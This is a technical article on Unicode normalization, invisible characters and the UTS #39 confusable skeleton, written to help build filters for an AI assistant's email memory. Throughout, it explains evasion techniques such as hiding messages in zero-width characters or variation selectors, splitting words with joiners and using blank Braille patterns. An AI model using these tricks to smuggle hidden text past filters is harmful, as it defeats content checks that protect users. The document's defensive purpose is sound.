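In the Unicode 16.0 data, a script by the developer paultendo found 1,402 single characters that the confusables table maps to a Latin letter or digit. NFKC converts 797 of them to Latin letters or digits, although in 31 cases it chooses a different one from the table. The other 605 look-alikes, including Cyrillic а, remain after NFKC.

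NFKC also leaves some styled Latin letters unchanged. Small capitals such as ᴀ (U+1D00) have no mapping because Unicode encodes them as separate phonetic letters. The white-on-black circled letter 🅐 (U+1F150) has none either, although NFKC converts the ordinary circled Ⓐ (U+24B6) to A. If a filter catches mathematical bold, a sender can switch to one of these styles.

In the example string, NFKC replaces the bold P and the superscript five:

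```
t = unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", s)
t == "P\u0430y\u200B\u202ElaP\u202C limit 105\U000E0074\U000E0065\U000E0061"    # True
"PayPal" in t    # False
```

The result still has 22 code points but takes up 38 bytes in UTF-8, down from 43. On most screens it appears as "PayPal limit 105", so the visible limit has fallen from 100,000 to 105. The rule for "PayPal" still doesn't match, because the Cyrillic letter, the invisible characters and the reversed "Pal" remain. The hidden "tea" remains too. NFKC_Casefold, a related operation that also converts text to lower case, does delete such invisible characters.

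## Why invisible characters survive both normalization forms

NFC and NFKC never delete characters because they use UnicodeData.txt, where an empty replacement field means that the character stays as it is. NFKC_Casefold can delete an invisible character because it uses a different data file, where an empty replacement means deletion.

### What each stage can change

Normalization can change a character only by replacing it according to its decomposition mapping, reordering it if it is a combining mark, or composing it with another character into a single one. Only composition reduces the number of code points, and the composed character still represents both parts.

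UnicodeData.txt has one line per character, with semicolons between the fields. The fourth field is the combining class and the sixth is the decomposition mapping:

```
00E9;LATIN SMALL LETTER E WITH ACUTE;Ll;0;L;0065 0301;;;;N;LATIN SMALL LETTER E ACUTE;;00C9;;00C9
0301;COMBINING ACUTE ACCENT;Mn;230;NSM;;;;;N;NON-SPACING ACUTE;;;;
200B;ZERO WIDTH SPACE;Cf;0;BN;;;;;N;;;;;
E0074;TAG LATIN SMALL LETTER T;Cf;0;BN;;;;;N;;;;;
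```

The é has a mapping and the accent has class 230, but the zero-width space and the tag letter have class 0 and an empty mapping field. A short Python test finds the same two values for all the zero-width characters, bidirectional controls and tag characters in these ranges:

```
groups = [(0x200B, 0x200F), (0x202A, 0x202E), (0x2066, 0x2069),
          (0xFEFF, 0xFEFF), (0xE0000, 0xE007F)]
all(unicodedata.decomposition(chr(c)) == "" and unicodedata.combining(chr(c)) == 0
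    for a, b in groups for c in range(a, b + 1))    # True
```

Composition has nothing to do with them either, because it works by reversing canonical mappings, and no canonical mapping contains any of these characters.

Invisible starters include more than format characters. In the core standard, the Unicode Consortium also gives class 0 to control characters, private-use characters and unassigned code points. If a sender uses an unassigned code point in the tag block, normalization leaves it unchanged too.

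### A joiner between a letter and its accent

Like the combining grapheme joiner, other invisible characters can stop normalization from changing their neighbours. With a zero-width joiner (U+200D) between them, an e and a combining acute accent do not become é:

| Stage | e and accent | e, joiner and accent |
|---|---|---|
| Input | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+200D U+0301 |
| After decomposition | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+200D U+0301 |
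| After sorting | U+0065 U+0301 | U+0065 U+200D U+0301 |
| After composition | U+00E9 | U+0065 U+200D U+0301 |

The three code points in the right-hand column have the classes 0, 0 and 230. Sorting can't move the accent past the joiner, because it only swaps code points whose classes are both above 0. In the last stage, the software looks for the nearest starter to the left of the accent and finds the joiner instead of the e. Unicode has no single character for a joiner with an acute accent, so nothing merges. In the standard's terminology, the accent is "blocked" from the e. NFKC gives the same result.

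Visible marks often don't block composition. The Unicode Consortium gives the example of a z followed by a short stroke, a cedilla, two dots below and an acute accent. The first three marks have combining classes 1, 202 and 220, all lower than the accent's 230, so NFC skips them and merges the accent with the z to make ź. A single joiner between the z and the accent would prevent this merge.

The choice of invisible character affects what a reader sees. The standard allows the two joiners inside a sequence of a letter and its marks, so software will usually still draw é. A zero-width space or a word joiner (U+2060) formally breaks the sequence, and the Unicode Consortium warns that this may produce a dotted circle or another visible disruption. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) is therefore a better choice for a sender who wants the split to go unnoticed.

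A zero-width space between the letters of a Korean syllable also stops NFC from combining them. NFC merges the consonant ᄀ (U+1100) and the vowel ᅡ (U+1161) into 가 (U+AC00) only if they are adjacent.

A filter that holds back Spanish emails containing the word "contraseña" ("password") will miss it if the sender writes the ñ as n, a joiner and a combining tilde, because neither normalization form removes the joiner. Deleting the joiner afterwards helps only if NFC runs again to combine the n and the tilde into ñ.

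### No later version can delete them

The Unicode Consortium's *Stability Policy for the Unicode Standard* prevents future versions of Unicode from making NFKC remove invisible characters, although the Consortium has acknowledged that attackers use them against AI applications. Under the policy, a character without a decomposition mapping can never receive one, and a character's combining class can never change. The zero-width space has no decomposition mapping and a combining class of 0, so neither will change.

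The Unicode Consortium also restricts composition, the third way of changing text. UAX #15 gives the example of Q with a caron. If the Consortium added a single character for it, NFC would still leave Q and the combining caron as two code points, because that pair had no composed form when the Consortium fixed the composition rules at version 3.1. The Consortium can add a new composition only if at least one of the two parts is also new, and it strongly discourages even that.

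Together these rules guarantee that any two Unicode versions from 4.1 onward normalize a string to the same result if both have assigned all its characters. Databases depend on this. If a store computed a fingerprint from the NFC form of each email and an upgrade changed that form, the store would treat every affected email as new. Search indexes would have a similar problem, because old entries would be in one form and new queries in another.

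The guarantee has two limits that matter for cleaning text. It doesn't cover unassigned code points, so the Consortium could in principle give a future character in one of those positions a mapping. And it covers normalization only. Other properties can change, including General_Category. The Unicode Consortium (2026) mentions that it originally classified U+200B as a space and later moved it to the format characters, to distinguish its role in line breaking from that of real spaces. Despite its name, the zero-width space is therefore not white space for current software, and Python's `strip()` function leaves it at the end of a string:

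```
"PayPal\u200B".strip() == "PayPal"    # False
```

The Consortium can still define other operations that delete invisible characters, as it did with NFKC_Casefold. It can also revise operations that the guarantee doesn't cover, such as the UTS #39 skeleton. The current version of the skeleton deletes many invisible characters that the Unicode 14.0 version kept.

### What invisible characters do in ordinary text

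All these families have legitimate uses, and deleting the characters can change what a reader sees:

| Text | Invisible characters in it | After deleting them |
|---|---|---|
| Flag of Wales | tag characters for g, b, w, l, s and a closing tag (U+E007F), after a black flag (U+1F3F4) | a plain black flag |
| Emoji of a woman at a computer | U+200D between a woman (U+1F469) and a laptop (U+1F4BB) | a woman, then a laptop |
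| Red heart emoji | U+FE0F after U+2764 | a black heart on some systems |
| Persian *tan-hā*, "bodies" | U+200C between *tan* and *hā* | *tanhā*, "alone" |
| Hindi *kṣa*, with its first consonant as a half-form | U+200D after the sign that removes the vowel | the two consonants as one combined shape |
| "C++" at the end of a Hebrew sentence | U+200E after the second plus sign | "++C" |

**Tag characters.** Tag characters were originally used to label languages. U+E0001 introduced a label, and the tag letters after it spelled out a language code such as "fr" for French. The Unicode Consortium has deprecated U+E0001 but not the tag letters, which emoji now use. The flags of England, Scotland and Wales each consist of a black flag, a region code in tag letters ("gbeng" for England) and a closing tag. The "tea" at the end of the example string uses the same set of letters but has no black flag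 before it and no closing tag after it. Normalization uses only each character's own data and its combining neighbours, so it can't distinguish "tea" from a flag's region code.

In Arabic script, most letters connect to the next one. The zero-width non-joiner (U+200C) prevents this where spelling requires it. *IDNA Contextual Rules (2010)*, a registry of characters allowed in internet domain names only in certain contexts, gives Persian as an example and adds that Indic scripts use the non-joiner to control how consonants combine. The zero-width joiner (U+200D) does roughly the reverse. According to r12a, a website with notes on writing systems, the marker for Islamic dates is the letter heh in its start-of-word shape, although no letter follows it. A joiner after the heh produces that shape.

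In languages such as Thai and Khmer, which don't normally put spaces between words, writers can insert a zero-width space to mark where a word ends, so that software can break a line there. Search software may also use it to find word boundaries, in which case deleting it would make retrieval worse.

At the start of a file, U+FEFF is the byte order mark, which indicates how the file encodes its text. Elsewhere, it is a zero-width no-break space, a role that the word joiner has since taken over. Some Windows programs put it at the start of files, and Python's ordinary UTF-8 decoder keeps it as the first character of the text, so two otherwise identical documents can have different fingerprints even if no one tried to hide anything. The `utf-8-sig` decoder removes the mark at the start of a file but not one that ended up in the middle when a program joined two files.

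Display software orders mixed Hebrew and English text by the direction of each letter. Punctuation takes its direction from the surrounding text, so the plus signs in "C++" can end up on the wrong side in a Hebrew sentence. The left-to-right mark (U+200E), a bidirectional control, keeps them in place by acting as an invisible Latin letter.

Isolates (U+2066 to U+2069) separate a piece of text from its surroundings, so that a Hebrew name in an English message doesn't disturb the order of a nearby number. Some translation software adds them automatically around every name it inserts, so a legitimate email can contain isolates that nobody typed. The right-to-left override (U+202E), which reverses "laP" in the example string, has fewer everyday uses. One is forcing a part number that mixes Hebrew letters, English letters and digits to run from right to left.

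The variation selector U+FE0F gives an emoji its colourful form, and U+FE0E gives it the black-and-white one. Other variation selectors select a particular form of a Chinese character, as in the Japanese names that NFC would otherwise alter.

The Unicode Consortium explains that a variation selector has no effect on the display if no registered variant exists for the character before it. There are 256 general-purpose variation selectors, one for each possible value of a byte, so a sender can hide any message as a row of selectors after a single letter.

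### Why NFKC has no mappings for them

NFC has to keep the non-joiner because removing it can change a word. In the Persian example, *tan-hā* and *tanhā* are different words with different shapes, so they can't be canonically equivalent.

NFKC leaves joiners in place because a compatibility mapping needs an ordinary character as its target. A superscript five is a kind of 5, so NFKC turns 10⁵ into 105, but a joiner isn't a variant of any visible character. The risk of merging two Persian words is a less convincing explanation for NFKC than for the other form, since NFKC already damages numbers.

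The Unicode Consortium instead lets the choice of characters to ignore depend on the task. For searching and sorting, it says that software should ignore most format controls, as a first approximation. It observes that the joiners are not meant to represent differences in meaning, although they sometimes do in practice, as in *tan-hā*. It also says that no exact list of characters to ignore would suit every search. For user names and other identifiers, it recommends against most invisible characters and offers NFKC_Casefold to remove them before a comparison.

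Software can safely remove every invisible character from a comparison key for the word "PayPal", but the stored text needs rules for keeping legitimate ones, because it may contain a Persian customer's complaint or a Welsh flag emoji that relies on them.

### The default-ignorable property

A developer who wants to remove invisible characters needs a list of them. The closest thing in the Unicode data is the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point, which marks characters that display software should leave invisible if it doesn't support them. The joiner is one of these, because it has no shape of its own. If a phone has no font for a Hindi letter, however, it should draw a box or another substitute so that the reader knows something is there.

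The Consortium computes the property from other data. It takes all format characters and variation selectors, adds a short list of special cases, and removes white space and a few format characters that should remain visible. In Unicode 16.0, the result was:

| Code points | Characters |
|---|---|
| U+00AD | soft hyphen |
| U+034F | combining grapheme joiner |
| U+061C | Arabic letter mark, a bidirectional control |
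| U+115F, U+1160, U+3164, U+FFA0 | Hangul fillers |
| U+17B4, U+17B5 | two invisible Khmer vowels |
| U+180B to U+180F | Mongolian variation selectors and vowel separator |
| U+200B to U+200F | zero-width space, joiners, left-to-right and right-to-left marks |
| U+202A to U+202E | bidirectional embeddings and overrides |
| U+2060 to U+206F | word joiner, invisible mathematical operators, isolates, deprecated controls |
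| U+FE00 to U+FE0F | 16 variation selectors |
| U+FEFF | byte order mark |
| U+FFF0 to U+FFF8 | unassigned |
| U+1BCA0 to U+1BCA3 | controls for shorthand |
| U+1D173 to U+1D17A | controls for musical notation |
| U+E0000 to U+E0FFF | tag characters, 240 more variation selectors, unassigned code points |

These ranges contain 4,174 code points, but only 405 had assigned characters in Unicode 16.0. The Consortium reserves the rest for future characters of the same kind, so that current software will already display nothing for them. A sender can use these unassigned code points now. A filter will catch them if it covers the property's full ranges instead of only the invisible characters its developer knows.

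Default_Ignorable_Code_Point is also a better basis for a filter than the Cf class. Cf omits some invisible characters, including variation selectors, the combining grapheme joiner and the Hangul fillers, and it includes some visible ones, such as U+06DD, the Arabic sign that encloses the verse number at the end of a Quranic verse. A program that deletes every Cf character would remove that sign from a quotation. The Cf test is easier to write in Python because the `unicodedata` module reports General_Category but not Default_Ignorable_Code_Point. The third-party `regex` module supports the property directly.

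"Default-ignorable" describes a fallback for display, so a character with this property can still have a visible effect. The soft hyphen is normally invisible, but the Unicode Consortium notes that software may draw a hyphen if it breaks the line there.

### Blank characters outside the property

Several characters look blank without being default-ignorable. The most useful to a sender is probably the blank Braille pattern (U+2800), a Braille cell with no raised dots. Unicode classes it as a symbol, so it passes filters that remove format characters, white space or default-ignorable characters. It has no mapping, so NFC and NFKC leave it unchanged. It leaves a visible gap in the middle of a word, but a reader will see nothing unusual at the end of a line.

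Spaces are outside the property for the same reason. They have no ink, but they have width, and a user can select them with the mouse. The line separator (U+2028) and paragraph separator (U+2029) count as white space too. Neither has a mapping, so both survive NFKC and can start a new line in software that supports them, even if an earlier filter removed all ordinary line breaks.

Control characters and private-use characters don't have the property either. The Unicode Consortium wants software to show a substitute for them when it can't interpret them, to avoid security problems. Much the same applies to the interlinear annotation characters (U+FFF9 to U+FFFB), which separate a text from notes that belong above it. If a program silently ignored them, the notes would run into the main text. Normalization keeps all of these characters, and a developer can't assume that users will see them,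 because not every program follows this advice.

### Spaces and fillers that NFKC does replace

NFKC does convert 15 special spaces to the ordinary space, including the no-break space, the full-width space and the thin space (U+2009). NFC changes only two of these, turning the en quad (U+2000) into an en space (U+2002) and the em quad (U+2001) into an em space (U+2003).

The boundary between what NFKC replaces and what it keeps runs between two neighbouring code points. In its official names list, the Unicode Consortium gives the hair space (U+200A) a compatibility mapping to the ordinary space. The next entry is the zero-width space, which has none:

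```
unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", "a\u200Ab") == "a b"         # True
unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", "a\u200Bb") == "a\u200Bb"    # True
```

A sender could hide a message in the spaces between words, using a thin space for 0 and a hair space for 1. NFKC destroys that message by converting both characters to ordinary spaces. The message would survive if the sender used the zero-width space for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner for 1, because NFKC leaves both unchanged.

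Of the 405 default-ignorable characters in Unicode 16.0, NFKC changes two, and it replaces both with another invisible character. They are the Hangul filler (U+3164) and its half-width version (U+FFA0). Fillers stand in for a missing part of a Korean syllable. The half-width filler maps to the ordinary one, which in turn maps to U+1160, the filler for a missing vowel:

```
unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", "\uFFA0") == "\u1160"    # True
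unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", "\u3164") == "\u1160"    # True
```

This replacement can make a filter fail. Suppose a developer adds U+3164 to a blocklist because people use it to create blank user names. If the filter runs after NFKC, it will never find that character, because NFKC has already turned it into U+1160. The blocklist needs all four fillers. Checking that the text contains at least one letter won't help either, because Unicode classes the fillers as letters, and Python's `"\u1160".isalpha()` returns `True`.

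## The confusable skeleton: folding letters that look alike

After NFKC, a filter for "PayPal" still misses the example string, partly because it contains a Cyrillic а. To match that letter with Latin a, a program needs data about how characters look, which the confusables table provides. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), the current text of UTS #39, explains how to compute a skeleton from this table. Two strings with the same skeleton are "confusable", meaning a reader could mistake one for the other.

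### Prototypes and the format of the table

The table gives each listed character a prototype, which is one or more ordinary characters that each stand for a basic shape. For example, Latin a stands for the shape it shares with Cyrillic а, so it is the prototype of both. The prototype of the ligature œ (U+0153) is two characters, o and e. A character that the table doesn't list is its own prototype.

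This is the line for the Cyrillic letter с:

```
0441 ; 0063 ; MA # ( с → c ) CYRILLIC SMALL LETTER ES → LATIN SMALL LETTER C #
```

The first field is the source character and the second is its prototype. The third always contains "MA", which has no function any more and remains only for the sake of older software. Everything after the first number sign is a comment. Some comments end with an intermediate character, as in the line for a Coptic letter:

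```
2CA5 ; 0063 ; MA # ( ⲥ → c ) COPTIC SMALL LETTER SIMA → LATIN SMALL LETTER C # →ϲ→
```

The Consortium derived this pair from two others: Coptic ⲥ with Greek ϲ (U+03F2), and Greek ϲ with Latin c. The second field already holds the end of the chain, so a program needs only one lookup per character.

The table had about 6,565 entries in the Unicode 16.0 data, according to paultendo. A few lines of Python count the entries in whichever version a developer has downloaded, and also define a function for trying out the look-up:

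```
table = {}
for line in open("confusables.txt", encoding="utf-8-sig"):
    fields = line.split("#")[0].split(";")
    if len(fields) > 2:
        target = [chr(int(code, 16)) for code in fields[1].split()]
        table[chr(int(fields[0], 16))] = "".join(target)

def fold(text):
    return "".join(table.get(c, c) for c in text)

len(table)    # number of entries
```

The `fold` function does only the look-up. The full skeleton algorithm also splits accented letters into their parts, deletes invisible characters and puts the text into display order. For ordinary English text, both give the same result.

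### "paypal", "scope" and the three classes of confusables

The Consortium uses the name "paypal" as an example, with Cyrillic а in place of both a's. It also gives the word "ѕсоре", in which all five letters are Cyrillic. The look-up turns both into plain Latin:

```
fold("p\u0430yp\u0430l") == "paypal"                # True
fold("\u0455\u0441\u043E\u0440\u0435") == "scope"    # True
```

The Latin words "paypal" and "scope" are their own skeletons, so each fake has the same skeleton as the word it imitates.

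UTS #39 sorts confusable pairs by script, meaning a set of letters such as Latin or Cyrillic. For each string, a program finds the scripts that all its characters have in common. Digits and most punctuation belong to every script, so they don't affect the result. The fake "pаypаl" has no script in common to all its letters, because p is only Latin and а is only Cyrillic. The program then compares the results for the two strings:

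| Class | Condition for two strings with the same skeleton | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Single-script | They share at least one script | "ljeto" (Croatian for "summer") with l and j as two characters, and with the single character ǉ (U+01C9) |
| Mixed-script | They share no script | Latin "paypal" and "pаypаl" with Cyrillic а |
| Whole-script | They share no script, and each string stays within one script | Latin "scope" and Cyrillic "ѕсоре" |

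Every whole-script pair is also a mixed-script pair, since "mixed" refers to the two strings together.

The classes matter because many filters check for words that mix alphabets, which catches "pаypаl" but misses the all-Cyrillic "ѕсоре". The Unicode Consortium warns that flagging every Cyrillic word that could pass for a Latin one also flags many legitimate words, because the table contains so many Latin–Cyrillic pairs. The Russian word сор ("litter"), for instance, has the skeleton "cop". An assistant that handles Russian email should therefore compare words with a list of names that matter to the user, such as banks and regular contacts.

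A domain name's ending can help show whether a look-alike is suspicious. In the Consortium's example, "сігсӀе", a Cyrillic look-alike of "circle", is unremarkable under the Cyrillic ending .рф but suspicious under .com. The ending is only a clue, because some legitimate addresses combine a name in one script with an ending in another.

### How the Consortium made the table

Erik van der Poel ran a program over many fonts to find characters with identical glyphs, and Mark Davis later did the same for Windows and Macintosh fonts. Volunteers from Google, IBM, Microsoft and other companies contributed more lists, some from native speakers of languages with other writing systems. The Consortium also drew on Unicode's compatibility mappings and still accepts submissions.

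It then checked the candidates in common fonts, mainly those that operating systems use for menus and address bars. It removed a pair only if the two characters were always distinct at ordinary sizes, so a pair that looks alike in one common font can stay in the table even if the characters are easy to tell apart in the user's font.

The Consortium's last step was transitive closure, which treats X and Z as confusable if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z. This produces some odd pairs. For example, the Turkish dotless ı (U+0131) counts as confusable with i because the two look the same with an acute accent, even though the missing dot is easy to see without one.

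The Consortium accepts these oddities because transitivity keeps the test fast. Every character belongs to exactly one group, so a program can compute one skeleton per name and look for an identical one. A numerical measure of similarity would be more precise, but the program might have to compare each new name with every stored name. The Consortium judged that such a measure would need much more computation and more sophisticated data, and it acknowledges that the simpler test is sometimes too inclusive.

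One alternative is to measure similarity in the fonts people see. Whisper Security's *Whisper visual-confusables (v1.0)* (2026) lists 2,402 pairs of characters and rates how closely each pair matches, pixel by pixel, in the three sets of fonts that browsers use for the address bar. These ratings suit checks on web addresses, but text in an assistant's memory has no single font. The same email may appear in a phone app, a browser and a terminal, so the broader table is a safer starting point for memory.

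### Look-alikes that the table misses

Each entry has a single code point as its source, so the table can't record that two sequences look alike if their individual characters don't. UTS #39 gives the Tamil word *shri* as an example. Writers can encode it in two ways that come out identical on some very common platforms:

| First letter | Code points |
|---|---|
| Tamil sha | U+0BB6 U+0BCD U+0BB0 U+0BC0 |
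| Tamil sa | U+0BB8 U+0BCD U+0BB0 U+0BC0 |

Sha and sa are easy to tell apart on their own, so an entry that merged them would make many different Tamil words match. Without such an entry, the two spellings of *shri* have different skeletons. This affects real names, since *shri* is also a title of respect.

Individual characters are missing from confusables.txt too. In *793 Unicode characters look like Latin letters but aren't (yet) in confusables.txt*, paultendo compared images of characters by computer and scored each pair for similarity. Of 426,509 pairs outside the table, 793 scored at least 0.7, the threshold for a likely look-alike. That is only 0.2% of the pairs, but an attacker needs just one that works. A high score doesn't prove that a person would be fooled, so these pairs are best treated as candidates.

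Version 17.0 of the table has no entry for the Georgian letter ი (U+10D8), which resembles o in four of the fonts tested. It does map another Georgian letter, U+10FF, to o, but paultendo points out that the rules for Georgian domain names permit U+10D8 but not U+10FF. He has submitted U+10D8 to the Consortium. His own software also adds eight Latin small capitals that the table lacks and that NFKC leaves unchanged.

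Matching skeletons are therefore good evidence that two names look alike, but different skeletons are weaker evidence that they don't.

### What the table does to ordinary English

Several ordinary ASCII characters have entries of their own. In the current version of UTS #39, a worked example turns the digit 1 into a lower-case l. The table also maps 0 to a capital O, capital I to l, and m to the two letters r and n. These are reasonable judgements about shape, since "rn" does resemble "m" in many fonts. Applied to a sentence, they are destructive:

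```
fold("I moved my meeting to room 101 at 10 am.")
# 'l rnoved rny rneeting to roorn lOl at lO arn.'
```

The look-up changed 11 of the sentence's 30 letters and digits. All 11 were correct before, and nobody was trying to deceive anyone.

A reader can still work out most of that sentence, and a language model probably can too. Other cases are beyond repair, because different words and numbers end up with the same skeleton:

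| First text | Second text | Skeleton of both |
|---|---|---|
| modem | modern | rnodern |
| Tom | Torn | Torn |
| Ill | 111 | lll |
| 10l (ten litres) | 101 | lOl |

Suppose someone writes in an email that Tom needs a new modem. The skeleton contains "Torn" and "rnodern", and a reader can't tell from it whether the sender wrote "modem" or "modern". In the example string, the look-up usefully turns the bold P and the Cyrillic а into "Pa", but it also turns "limit 10" into "lirnit lO".

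The skeleton does more damage to text in other languages. The table maps the Bengali digit four, ৪ (U+09EA), to 8 because the two look alike. A four in a Bengali price therefore becomes an eight, whereas NFKC would leave it unchanged. Russian text becomes a mixture of Cyrillic and Latin, because the look-up replaces only the Cyrillic letters that have a Latin look-alike.

The entry for m also confused a developer who used a JSON file derived from the table. He expected other versions of the letter but found only "rn" listed as a look-alike, and he suspected a bug (michaelbutler, in *Issue with the json file*). The likely explanation is that "rn" is the prototype of the whole group, so the table maps the other m-like characters to "rn" rather than to m.

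A filter can fail for the same reason. If it folds incoming text and then searches for "Amazon", it never finds the name, not even in an honest email:

```
"Amazon" in fold("Your Amazon order")          # False
fold("Amazon") in fold("Your Amazon order")    # True
```

The software has to fold the search term as well as the text.

### Why the standard forbids skeletons as cleaned text

The Unicode Consortium states that the mappings "should definitely not be used as a 'normalization' of identifiers", such as user names. A skeleton can mix scripts and may not be a valid identifier. The Consortium compares it to a hash code, an intermediate value that programs use for comparison and never display. A string's skeleton can also change when the Consortium revises the mappings.

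The warning applies even more to prose. A site can reject a suspicious user name and ask for another with little loss to the user, but an assistant can't ask the sender of every email to choose different words. Folding can also change the numbers in an email, as NFKC can. The Consortium built the table mainly for characters allowed in identifiers, so it had no reason to preserve the meaning of a sentence.

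Running the look-up on stored emails would alter nearly all of them, because it changes the letter m. Few emails contain the disguises it removes, such as a Cyrillic а inside an English word. Some developers may still be tempted to use it, because it removes so many disguises in one pass.

### Where the table and NFKC disagree

NFKC identifies a character by what Unicode lists it as a variant of, while the table goes by its shape. They often agree. Both turn the bold 𝐏 into P, for instance. The 31 characters on which paultendo found them to differ fall into these groups:

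| Characters | Number | Confusables table | NFKC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long s, ſ (U+017F) | 1 | f | s |
| Styled capital I, such as bold 𝐈 (U+1D408) | 16 | l | I |
| Styled zero, such as bold 𝟎 (U+1D7CE) | 7 | O | 0 |
| Styled one, such as bold 𝟏 (U+1D7CF) | 7 | l | 1 |

In the first of two posts, he argued that developers should run NFKC before the look-up. NFKC correctly turns "teſt" into "test", so the table's entry for the long s, which would produce "teft", never applies. He therefore recommended a shorter table that leaves out everything NFKC already handles. It has 613 entries, including the eight small capitals, and a site would use it only to reject names, never to rewrite them.

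In *Unicode ships one confusable map. You need two*, paultendo then looked for systems that detect look-alikes without NFKC. He expected to find only a few, but none of the systems he surveyed ran NFKC as part of the look-up. He reports that the UTS #39 algorithm uses NFD, which splits accented letters as NFC does but doesn't recombine them. The widely used Unicode library ICU follows the standard, and the Chromium browser relies on ICU. The Rust compiler uses NFC because NFKC would merge two forms of the letter pi that mathematicians want to keep apart. The Python library confusable_homoglyphs looks up characters without normalizing them.

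He therefore withdrew his claim that the 31 entries were wrong. The entries correctly describe what the characters look like, which is what a skeleton is for. His software now offers both the short table, for use after NFKC, and a full one with about 1,400 entries for Latin look-alikes.

The later view is the better one, and the conflict is also smaller than the number 31 suggests. The table has entries for ordinary I, 0 and 1 as well as for the styled versions. If NFKC first turns the bold 𝐈 into I, the full table then turns I into l, which is the result it gives for 𝐈 directly. The zeros and ones also end up the same either way. Only the long s produces a different skeleton:

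```
nfkc = lambda text: unicodedata.normalize("NFKC", text)
fold("\U0001D408") == fold(nfkc("\U0001D408"))    # True: l both times
fold("\u017F") == fold(nfkc("\u017F"))            # False: f, then s
```

The styled capital I's cause a real conflict only if the software converts text to lower case between the two steps. NFKC turns them into I, lowercasing turns I into i, and i has a different shape from l.

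The same problem arises without any styled letters. In many fonts, "PayPaI" with a capital I at the end looks identical to "PayPal". The look-up turns that I into l, so the fake name matches the real one. If the software converts the name to lower case first, it gets "paypai" and finds no match. For this reason, Ergo, a chat server that uses skeletons to stop people from imitating each other's nicknames, computes the skeleton first and changes the case afterwards.

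That order also stops some harmless spellings of the same name from matching, since "Intel" has the skeleton "lntel" while "intel" keeps its i. A developer can solve this by comparing names twice, once ignoring case and once by skeleton, and reviewing any name that matches either way. The first comparison can use NFKC, which also matches "ſteve" with "steve", whereas the skeleton of "ſteve" is "fteve".

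### Names, domains and account labels

Skeletons work best for comparing short identifiers with a list of known ones. *C++ Identifier Security using Unicode Standard Annex 39* describes a proposed warning for the GCC compiler that works this way. The compiler computes a skeleton for every new name in a program and warns the programmer if a different name already has the same skeleton. It doesn't change either name.

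An assistant can treat its memory similarly. An entry made from an email might contain the sender's name, the domain of the sender's address, a label such as "PayPal business account", and a summary of the message. Skeletons suit the first three. Suppose the memory already lists paypal.com as the user's payment provider and an email arrives from "pаypаl.com", which contains Cyrillic letters. The skeletons match but the strings differ, so the software can hold back the new entry and ask the user. It doesn't need to ask if the strings are identical.

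Software usually transmits a domain name with non-ASCII letters in an ASCII code that begins with "xn--". The skeleton of that code doesn't show which other names the domain name looks like, so the assistant has to decode the name before comparing it.

Ergo's developers removed the entry that maps "m" to "rn" because it caused false alarms among nicknames. An assistant might do the same for first names, since people called Tom are more common than impostors using "Torn". The entry is worth keeping for domains because "rnicrosoft.com" is a plausible fake made entirely of ASCII letters. No normalization form changes it and a check for mixed alphabets doesn't flag it, but it has the same skeleton as "microsoft.com".

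Message text, summaries, amounts, dates and reference numbers should keep their original characters. Software can still screen a folded copy of a message, as with NFKC. But it shouldn't delete anything automatically after a match, because a message about a modern kitchen will match a search for "modem".

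## What the skeleton does with invisible and reordering characters

A fake "PayPal" can differ from the real name by a single zero-width space. Up to version 15.0 of UTS #39, the skeleton algorithm kept invisible characters, so the two names had different skeletons. Since version 15.1, it has deleted default-ignorable characters, which software should normally display as nothing, so the skeletons match. The current version also puts the text into display order before the deletion, which turns the reversed "laP" in the example string back into "Pal". Some libraries skip one or both steps.

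### The version that added the deletion

In the text that the Unicode Consortium published for Unicode 14.0 in August 2021, computing a skeleton took three steps:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Replace each character with its prototype from the confusables table.
3. Convert the result to NFD again.

NFD splits accented letters into their parts, so the table can match accented look-alikes without listing each one. For example, NFD turns Latin á (U+00E1) into Latin a followed by an acute accent. A Cyrillic а followed by the same accent becomes the same two code points when the look-up replaces the Cyrillic а with Latin a.

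Nothing in these steps deletes a character. In Python, with the `fold` function for the look-up and the example string in `s`:

```
def skeleton_14(text):
    nfd = unicodedata.normalize("NFD", text)
    return unicodedata.normalize("NFD", fold(nfd))

skeleton_14(s) == ("Pay\u200B\u202ElaP\u202C lirnit lO\u2075"
                   "\U000E0074\U000E0065\U000E0061")    # True
```

The result has 23 code points, one more than the original, because the m became "rn". All six invisible characters are still there.

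For user names, the gap was smaller than it looks, because the 14.0 text already advised against default-ignorable characters in identifiers, except for the two joiners in certain contexts. A site that followed this advice would have rejected a name with a zero-width space before computing any skeleton, but emails and web pages have no such rule.

A July 2022 Unicode Consortium draft for version 15.0 has the same three steps. The deletion first appears in the draft for version 15.1, which lists it among the changes for 15.1 and lists nothing similar for 15.0. The public notice for that draft, the Unicode Consortium's *Proposed Update UTS #39, Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2023), mentions better handling of default-ignorable characters and links the new text to version 15.1, which was released in September 2023.

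### internalSkeleton: deletion before the look-up

The current text, for version 18.0, splits the work between two functions. The Unicode Consortium calls the first one internalSkeleton. It consists of the three old steps with the deletion inserted after the first:

1. Convert the string to NFD.
2. Delete every character with the property Default_Ignorable_Code_Point.
3. Replace each remaining character with its prototype.
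4. Convert the result to NFD again.

The third-party `regex` module makes this a short function:

```
import regex

def internal_skeleton(text):
    nfd = unicodedata.normalize("NFD", text)
    visible = regex.sub(r"\p{Default_Ignorable_Code_Point}", "", nfd)
    return unicodedata.normalize("NFD", fold(visible))

internal_skeleton(s) == "PaylaP lirnit lO\u2075"    # True
```

The zero-width space, the two bidirectional controls and the hidden "tea" are gone. The second half of the name is still backwards, because deleting the override doesn't reverse the letters it affected.

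The deletion also removes a joiner placed between a letter and its accent to disguise a word. internalSkeleton therefore produces the same n and tilde for the disguised "contraseña" as for one with an ordinary ñ. If the deletion brings two accents together in the wrong order, the final NFD sorts them.

The skeleton also removes some legitimate differences, which does little harm in a comparison key. Persian *tan-hā* and *tanhā* now have the same skeleton, and the flags of England, Scotland and Wales all become a plain black flag.

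Blank characters without the property stay, so "Pay", a blank Braille pattern (U+2800) and "Pal" do not have the same skeleton as "PayPal".

### bidiSkeleton: display order first

The second function, bidiSkeleton, takes a string and the direction of the paragraph that contains it. The direction can be left to right (LTR), right to left (RTL) or FS, for "first strong", which means that the first letter with a direction of its own decides. The function has four steps:

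1. Put the characters in display order, using the Unicode Bidirectional Algorithm, the same rules that display software follows.
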